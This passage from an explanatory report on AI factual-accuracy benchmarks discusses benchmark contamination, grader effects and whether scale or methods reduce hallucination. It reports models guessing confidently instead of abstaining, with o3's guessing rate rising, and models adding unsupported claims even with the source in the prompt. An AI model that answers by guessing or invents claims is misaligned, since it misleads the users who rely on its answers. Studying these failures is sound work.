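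The original set was also less varied than its size suggests. It included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of all answers were dates. A model could therefore get a low score mainly because it is bad at dates.

A model may also have seen the questions in training. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen questions from SimpleQA Verified. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of their questions to reduce this risk. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Training on the public questions should have raised those scores, so contamination does not seem to explain the recent gains on that test.

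The choice of grader also affects scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its general index of model ability, and scores rose slightly though the models being graded had not changed. A difference of a point or two between models tested months apart is therefore weak evidence of progress.

Finally, accuracy in short answers may not carry over to long ones, a question Wei and colleagues leave open. A model can easily abstain on a single question, but in a long reply it has to select which of many claims to leave out.

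### How the predictions fared

People who saw data, size or compute as the barrier were right about the direction of change but underestimated its speed. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 67% in the ten months to September 2026. Training compute would have grown only about fourfold in that time, assuming fivefold growth a year. The straight-line extrapolation to 10^18 parameters did not predict such a rise in accuracy, although an S-shaped curve allows for one.

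The scores do not isolate the effect of any one of the three resources, because developers usually increase them together and also improve their methods. When Grok 4 ranked first for accuracy in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that more parameters and more pretraining compute might explain the result. The prediction that gains would be concentrated on common facts was right only about the most obscure questions, which even very large open models still answer badly.

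The results best matched the prediction of the methods view. Models with the same accuracy had very different error rates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors than its predecessor with no more knowledge. The 2025 rise in errors on PersonQA also supports this view, since the guessing rate increased even as o3's knowledge grew. Cost was not the obstacle, since Claude 4.5 Haiku had a better net score than GPT-5 in November 2025 even though Jackson and colleagues found Haiku substantially cheaper to run.

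Access to search nearly eliminated errors on short factual questions, which supports the view that checking is the barrier. The results for supplied text fit that view less well, because models added unsupported claims even with the source in the prompt. The test results are also weak evidence about the commercial side of the argument, because a company may accept more abstention on a benchmark than in a consumer product.

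Better methods and more knowledge can partly substitute for each other in lowering the error rate. At its current accuracy of 68%, Fable 5.1 would need a guessing rate of about 3% to reach an error rate of 1%, close to the 4% that Gemini 4 Argon achieved at a lower accuracy. At its current guessing rate of 69%, Fable 5.1 would need an accuracy of about 98.6%. Reducing guessing alone would leave nearly a third of the questions without a right answer, while raising accuracy would also bring the model close to the coverage goal.
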